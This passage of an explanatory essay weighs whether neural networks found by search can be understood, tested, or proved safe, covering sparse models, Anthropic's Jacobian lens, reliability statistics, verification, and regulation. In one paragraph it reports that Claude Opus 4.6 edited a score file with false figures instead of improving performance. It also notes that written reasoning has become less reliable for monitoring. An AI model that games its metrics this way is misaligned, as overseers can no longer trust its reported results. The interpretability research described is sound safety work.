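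Sparse models, however, need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues picked three circuits that looked simple and spent about a day analysing each by hand. Larger sparse models offered a better trade-off between ability and legibility, but the researchers had trouble keeping models legible beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect sparse models ever to match the most capable models. They also raised the possibility that capable models do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description", which is close to Wolfram's view.

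Wolfram argued that machine learning would probably lose much of its power if people forced it to be understandable. Results from sparse models partly support him, since making the models legible took much more compute. But some of that extra compute is needed because current hardware and training methods suit ordinary models, and Gao and colleagues see considerable room for improvement there.

Later work has examined single weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that people can explain a substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse models one at a time. This was not true of an ordinary model tested for comparison.

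Gao and colleagues also tried to use sparse models to explain ordinary ones. They trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with a translation between the two at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change across, the ordinary model became much more likely to output the other type. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, worked less well. The researchers called these results preliminary.

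### Reading words inside a commercial model

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published a partial account of a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces a tool called the Jacobian lens. For each layer of the model, the tool calculates how a small change in the layer's activity would affect the chance of each word appearing in the output, immediately or later, and averages the results over 1,000 texts. The researchers can then list the words that the layer's activity at any moment makes more likely.

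In one example from Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a model answered 8 to the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Partway through the layers, "spider" appeared on the lens's list, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered 6. In another test, they replaced the pattern for "France" with the one for "China" while asking about the country's capital, language, continent and currency, and all four answers changed to match. These changes show that the patterns the lens found affect the model's answers and are not just by-products.

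The lens picks out a set of patterns that the researchers call the J-space. When they split the model's representation of a concept into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it, the inside part typically held only 6% to 7% of the variation. Yet when they swapped only that part for another concept's, the new concept was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped only the outside part.

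But the J-space accounted for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's activity at any layer, and in roughly the first third of the layers the lists were mostly meaningless. When the researchers removed the J-space's most active contents, the model could still write fluently and answer multiple-choice questions, but it could do little multi-step reasoning. In another test, they changed "Spanish" to "French" in the J-space while the model was working on a Spanish passage. The model then identified the language as French, but when asked to continue the passage, it wrote in good Spanish. Something outside the J-space was handling the language, and the lens doesn't show how.

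Even when the lens works, it produces only a list of words, which explains little. The word "spider" shows which intermediate step the model reached, but not how it got from webs to spiders. The lens, which the researchers call an imperfect tool, also finds only concepts that match a single item in the model's vocabulary, usually a word or part of one.

The lens is already useful for some purposes, though. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic asked it to improve a system's performance score, and the model edited the score file instead. As it typed the false figures, "manipulation" appeared on the list. An inspector could use a warning like that without understanding the rest of the computation. Anthropic tested the lens mainly on its own models, but it has released the code, and the explainer *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model.

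Many language models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and anyone can read it without special tools. But in September 2026 OpenAI reported that its newest model's written reasoning had become less reliable for monitoring the model. Written reasoning helps people understand a model only to the extent that it reflects what the model is doing, so further training can make the model harder to understand even if the text stays readable.

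### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

People can sometimes learn from a network without understanding its mechanism. In a 2025 study in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Lisa Schut and colleagues tried to learn from AlphaZero by looking for patterns in its internal activity that corresponded to strategic ideas in chess. They kept an idea only if another network could learn it from examples and it wasn't already common in human games.

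Four grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated these ideas, studied AlphaZero's choices in similar positions, and tried a new set. All four did better the second time. They got no verbal explanation, so they had to work out the ideas from the moves.

The study had only four players and no comparison group who practised without AlphaZero's moves, so some of the improvement may have come from practice or from easier positions. But it does suggest that people, or at least lifelong experts, can learn some of what a search finds. A grandmaster who has picked up an idea can use it in her own games, which is a kind of understanding, but it wouldn't help an engineer predict when the network will make a mistake.

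### How fast the explanations grow

Whether networks are becoming easier to understand depends on how fast researchers' methods improve and how fast the networks grow. Suppose people can explain 10% of what the most capable networks do, and each year for three years the amount they can explain doubles while the amount there is to explain triples. They could then explain eight times as much as before, but their share would have fallen to 10% × (2/3)³, or about 3%.

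Any particular network is easier to understand now than it was a few years ago. In 2023 Nanda and colleagues gave a nearly complete account of a network with about 226,000 weights that had learned to add. By 2026 researchers could read some of the intermediate steps in a commercial language model and change its answers by editing them. But the accounts have become less complete as the networks have grown, and nobody has explained Claude Sonnet 4.5 as thoroughly as Nanda and colleagues explained their adding network.

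Explaining a whole model by hand is impractical. Suppose a sparse model has ten million nonzero weights, and a researcher can explain ten a day, roughly the number of connections in the circuit for quotation marks. One person working 250 days a year would need 4,000 years. A team of 1,000 would need four years, and by then the model would be long out of date. Ordinary models would take longer because they have far more weights, and each weight can play a part in many tasks. Researchers would have to automate most of the work and check that the automated explanations were true.

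Some specialists have lowered their aims. In 2025, the interpretability team that Nanda now leads at Google DeepMind reported that a popular method of separating out a network's concepts was worse than simpler techniques at detecting harmful requests. Later that year, the team said it was shifting from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely towards partial methods it could test on practical problems. Anthropic is more optimistic, and describes the J-space as evidence that Claude's internals have organised themselves.

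These views are compatible because a network can have an orderly part that people can read and a much larger part that they can't, as the J-space results suggest. Nobody seems to have measured how the readable share changes from one generation of models to the next. Researchers could do this by running the same tests on each new model, such as checking how often an explanation correctly predicts the effect of an untried edit. Without such a measure, it seems most likely that people understand more about networks every year but understand a smaller share of what the newest ones do.

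## Does legibility matter if an artefact can be tested or proved correct?

Companies already rely on neural networks that nobody can fully explain, mostly because the networks have done well in tests. Alex Flint thinks tests alone are enough only for simple artefacts. In *Search versus design* he argued that people can't trust something as complicated as an aircraft or an autonomous car without an account of how its parts work. He likewise doesn't use code he finds on a website until he understands it.

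Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, disagreed in the discussion of the essay. He considered Flint's example of a neural network that sorts numbers when one wrong answer would kill people. Shah agreed that an ordinary sorting program would be better. But if he had to choose between the network and a human, he would choose the network, as long as it had passed several million tests and would only be given lists like those tested. He wrote that it would be better still not to have a system in which a single wrong answer is catastrophic.

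Flint called this a low bar, since humans are terrible at sorting numbers. He added that it is extremely hard to build a system that can survive the failure of any small part, such as the function that picks the larger of two numbers. Shah replied that nuclear reactors and factories already depend on people. He thought that if many lives depended on a person or a network sorting perfectly, the system should be redesigned.

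Flint conceded that his example was unrealistic, but he thought a powerful AI system must meet some conditions without exception, such as never pushing the temperature of the atmosphere beyond what people can survive. He argued that engineers could be sure it would meet them only by looking inside the system. Shah agreed that such conditions matter, but doubted that every output has to meet a tight constraint, because a network doesn't rethink its goals each time it acts. He was more concerned that its goals might change in some strange situation, or as the world became less like its training.

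They disagree partly about how rarely an artefact has to fail, and we can calculate how much testing a given failure rate requires.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a component fails with the same probability *p* on every trial, independently of the other trials. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If this chance is below 5%, a clean record would be surprising, so we can rule out that value of *p* with 95% confidence. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives an upper limit of

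*p* ≈ 3/*n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After three million sorted lists without a mistake, we can be 95% confident that the network fails at most about once in a million lists. If it sorts ten lists a day, that is at most one mistake every 270 years or so. If it sorts ten lists a second, it could be one every 28 hours.

Aviation has much stricter requirements. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, cite a common requirement that airliners have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. The requirement formally excluded software faults, but they thought it unreasonable to exempt software from numerical targets when other risks have them. The target is less extreme than it sounds, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying ten hours a day would fly about 110 million hours in 30 years. Over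 that time, a system that just met the target would still have about a one in ten chance of a catastrophic failure.

To demonstrate this failure rate by testing, engineers would need three billion hours without a failure. That would take about 340,000 years with one copy of the system, or 34 years with 10,000 copies. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered an even stricter target, one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. A system that just met it would run for ten billion hours on average before failing. With 10,000 copies running, engineers would wait an average of 114 years to see one failure.

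Fixing faults as they appear doesn't help enough, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first and the rare ones remain. Littlewood and Strigini analysed a command and control system whose average time to the next failure rose 3.6-fold while total testing time rose nearly 12-fold. They also cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

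Most artefacts don't need to be nearly this reliable. If an emergency shutdown system is allowed to fail once in 10,000 uses, about 30,000 tests without a failure are enough. Testing can even establish extreme reliability when a system is rarely used and quick to test. Butler and Finelli calculated that 16 days of testing would be enough for a system that receives one input a month and takes a tenth of a second to test on each input, though they warned that systems used this rarely usually take longer to run.

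So Shah is right about ordinary requirements, and Flint is right that tests can't establish the most extreme ones. But understanding the design can't establish them either. Littlewood and Strigini also considered how much confidence a good development method can give engineers. If a method has produced ten successful products out of ten, and we know nothing else about it, our best estimate of the chance that the eleventh will succeed is 11/12. That is far too little confidence for a requirement of one failure in a billion hours. Some complex systems have proved extremely reliable. American telephone switches, for example, reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large failure in 1990. But people learned this by running many copies for years.

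### When use stops resembling the tests

The 3/*n* rule assumes that the tests are a fair sample of real use. Suppose the three million test lists left out a kind of list that makes up 1% of real use. The tests provide no information about that 1%, so the network might fail on all of it, which would make its real failure rate one in 100, or 10,000 times the calculated limit. The evolved tone circuit, which had passed all its tests, had the same problem when the laboratory got colder.

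Bridge engineers can allow for such surprises by making a bridge stronger than it needs to be. Littlewood and Strigini point out that this rarely works for software, which usually fails because of a particular combination of events rather than too much load. They add that engineers can't infer how reliable a program will be in one environment from its measured reliability in another.

An attacker can also choose the inputs. Zittrain's *Intellectual Debt* describes how MIT students altered a photograph of a cat too slightly for people to notice, yet Google's image classifier classified it as guacamole with complete confidence. They also painted a model turtle that the classifier labelled as a rifle from every angle. Millions of tests with ordinary photographs would probably not have revealed this weakness, because ordinary photographs don't contain such alterations.

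Legibility helps with testing because knowing how an artefact works can suggest what to test. The researchers who worked out how a sparse language model counts brackets knew to try long nested lists, and the model got them wrong. Someone without that knowledge might have tested the model for a long time before trying such a list.

### Backups that fail together

Shah's other proposal was to build systems that can survive a component's failure. Engineers often do this by running several copies of a component and using the majority output. If three copies each fail on one input in a million, and their failures are independent, two or more will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion.

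Separately written versions of a program don't fail independently, though. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of the same program written separately and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if they had failed independently.

Different versions of a program can fail together more often than they would by chance, because some inputs are hard for all of them. Suppose two versions each fail on one input in 1,000. If their failures were independent, both would fail on one input in a million. But if all the failures come from the hardest 1% of inputs, where each version independently fails one time in ten, both will fail on 1% of those hard inputs. That is one in 10,000 of all inputs, or 100 times as often. Neural networks trained on the same data may well have this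 problem too, since the same unusual cases will be missing from their training.

It is safer to use a backup that works differently, such as the short program that checks each list the network has sorted. This supports Shah, because nobody has to understand the network. It also partly supports Flint, because people must understand the checker to trust the system, and few tasks are as easy to check as sorting.

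### Proofs that nobody has to follow

In formal verification, engineers write a specification, which is a precise statement of what the artefact must do. A computer then checks a proof that the artefact meets the specification for every permitted input, whereas tests cover only a sample. The artefact can come from search, and nobody needs to understand it or read the proof.

For example, in 1987 the computer scientist Massalin described a "superoptimizer" that tried sequences of processor instructions, shortest first, until it found one that did a given job. One job was to output 1 for a positive number, 0 for zero and −1 for a negative number. A readable program does this by asking whether the number is above zero and then whether it is below zero. The superoptimizer found a program of four instructions that doesn't ask either question. The number starts in a storage location *a*, and the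 answer ends up in another, *b*. The processor also keeps a digit *c*, which it sets to 1 when an addition carries or a subtraction borrows beyond the available digits, and to 0 otherwise. The program is:

1. Replace *a* with *a* + *a*.
2. Replace *b* with *b* − *b* − *c*.
3. Replace *a* with 0 − *a* − *c*.
4. Replace *b* with *b* + *b* + *c*.

The processor stores only negative numbers with a 1 as their first binary digit, so doubling a number produces a carry exactly when the number is negative. The third instruction borrows unless *a* and *c* are both 0.

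| After instruction | Positive number | Zero | Negative number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | *c* = 0 | *c* = 0 | *c* = 1 |
| 2 | *b* = 0, *c* = 0 | *b* = 0, *c* = 0 | *b* = −1, *c* = 1 |
| 3 | *b* = 0, *c* = 1 | *b* = 0, *c* = 0 | *b* = −1, *c* = 1 |
| 4 | *b* = 1 | *b* = 0 | *b* = −1 |

The table is a proof that people can follow, but a computer can prove the same thing without it. The numbers have 32 binary digits, so the computer can run the found program and the readable one on all 2³² (about 4.3 billion) possible inputs and confirm that their outputs always match. For programs with too many inputs to try, a program called a solver can look for an input that gives different outputs, and can sometimes prove that none exists.

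Somebody still has to understand the specification. If a sorting program's specification requires only that the output be in order, the program can meet it by always returning an empty list. Nobody can write a complete specification for recognising cats, though engineers can sometimes prove narrower facts, such as that a slight change in brightness won't change a network's answer for a particular picture.

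A specification can also be precise but wrong. Boeing added software to its 737 Max 8 that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high, and two of the aircraft crashed. Zittrain attributes the crashes to a series of awkward changes to an old design. A valid proof that the software always responded to the sensor in this way wouldn't have helped when the sensor was wrong.

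Littlewood and Strigini also worried that a proof may contain a mistake, though they expected better techniques to make this much less likely. Their more fundamental concern was that a proof is about a formal description of the product and its surroundings, and the real product may differ from that description. A proof about the logic diagram of Thompson's circuit would have missed the physical effects that made the circuit work. In 1993 they knew of no application for which a proof gave practically complete assurance. Computer scientists have since produced machine-checked proofs for CompCert, a compiler, and seL4, the core of an operating system, but people designed both with the proof in mind.

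### Intellectual debt

Even if each artefact found by search passes its tests, the lack of explanations may cause trouble as people adopt more of these artefacts. Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, called this lack "intellectual debt" in 2019. People take on the debt when they accept an answer that works without finding out why it works, and they clear it if they find an explanation later. He adapted the term from "technical debt", which programmers use for the extra work that hasty changes to their software will require later.

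Zittrain worries that systems nobody understands will interact. His example is two Amazon booksellers that used simple pricing rules. Every day, one priced its copy of a book about flies at 99.83% of the second seller's price, and the second priced its copy at 127.059% of the first's. Together the rules raised both prices by about 27% a day, which would take a $100 book to $1.7 million in 41 days. The cheaper copy was priced at about $1.7 million when the biologist Michael Eisen looked into it.

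Both pricing rules were legible, so the example doesn't show that illegible parts cause such problems. But Eisen worked them out from a few days of prices and could then explain what had gone wrong. If two neural networks had set the prices, he might have seen the same rise without being able to explain it.

Zittrain makes a similar point about drugs whose mechanisms are unknown. He argues that the number of tests for harmful interactions must grow exponentially with the number of these drugs. This is true if researchers test every combination, since twenty drugs can form more than a million combinations of two or more, though only 190 of these are pairs. In practice, he writes, people discover many interactions after the drugs are on sale.

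He is most concerned about science. Companies may be satisfied with answers that have no theory behind them, and they may hold the data that academics would need to develop one. A theory is useful even when the answers are good, because people can notice when it stops working well. He does not want people to refuse useful answers, and thinks it would be pedantic to turn down a life-saving drug because nobody knows how it works. He proposes keeping a record of where people rely on unexplained answers, so researchers can start with the most dangerous ones.

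### The record of medicines

Medicine has the longest record of this kind of debt. Zittrain dates aspirin's discovery to 1897 and its explanation to 1995, although the pharmacologist John Vane had shown in 1971 that it stops the body from making substances involved in pain and inflammation. The 1995 work showed in atomic detail how it does this. Either way, people took aspirin for more than 70 years before anyone could explain it. Doctors also treat conditions such as Parkinson's disease with deep-brain stimulation, which uses implanted electrodes. According to The Living Library, they had been doing so for more than twenty years without knowing how it worked.

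In 1957, a West German company began selling a sedative called thalidomide. More than 10,000 babies were born with severe defects after their mothers took it during pregnancy. Nobody knew how the drug worked, but the more immediate failure was that the company hadn't properly tested its effects in pregnancy. Researchers didn't identify the main protein thalidomide acts on until 2010. By then, doctors were already using the drug to treat a blood cancer, under strict rules to keep it away from pregnant women. Knowing who was at risk let them use it much more safely, even without knowing how it worked.

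Knowing a mechanism doesn't guarantee safety either. In the early 1980s, researchers linked aspirin to Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness in children recovering from viral infections. Vane had explained a decade earlier how aspirin relieves pain, but researchers found the link by comparing children who had the syndrome with children who didn't.

These cases suggest that people can often manage without an explanation if they watch carefully for harm and the artefact stays the same. Aspirin is the same molecule it was in 1897, so a century of experience with it is still relevant. AI companies often replace a neural network within a year, and some of what people learned from the old one may not apply to the new one. A drug's side effects usually harm one patient at a time, whereas a fault in a widely used network could affect all its users at once.

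### What safety regulators accept

*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* examines IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems. The paper notes that the standard highly recommends statistical testing of software at its strictest safety level, while recognising that such tests can hardly ever demonstrate extreme reliability.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing rules for components that learn from data. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that EASA opened a three-month consultation on its first proposal in November 2025 and planned a second for 2026. EASA intends the rules to maintain the current level of safety. The proposal was not yet binding.

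In a 2026 paper, EASA asks for evidence that a system works safely and reliably within a "declared operational domain", the conditions in which its makers say people can use it. This addresses the assumption that use will resemble the tests. Even Thompson's circuit could have such a domain, limited to one particular chip and a narrow range of temperatures. Manufacturers would also have to control how they collect, select and label data, because EASA considers a learned model's behaviour inseparable from its data and training.

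EASA also asks for explanations, but at a level suited to the safety risk and the situation. These explanations should help people understand the system's purpose, limits, assumptions and outputs. That is much less than the account of every part that Flint wanted. A manufacturer could describe when a network is unreliable without knowing what most of its weights do.

Manufacturers may also want to retrain a component after regulators have approved it. In the United States, a 2022 law allows the Food and Drug Administration to approve a medical device together with a plan for changing it later. In that plan, a manufacturer can describe how it will retrain a learned component and test the result, without having to explain how the component works.

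EASA based its rulemaking on guidance for systems that leave people an active role, either by assisting them or by cooperating with them, and has drafted further guidance for more autonomous ones. A person can be the kind of backup Shah wanted only if she can tell when the system is wrong. A pilot can look out of the window to check a system that finds the runway with a camera, but she would find it much harder to check one that predicts when an engine part will wear out.
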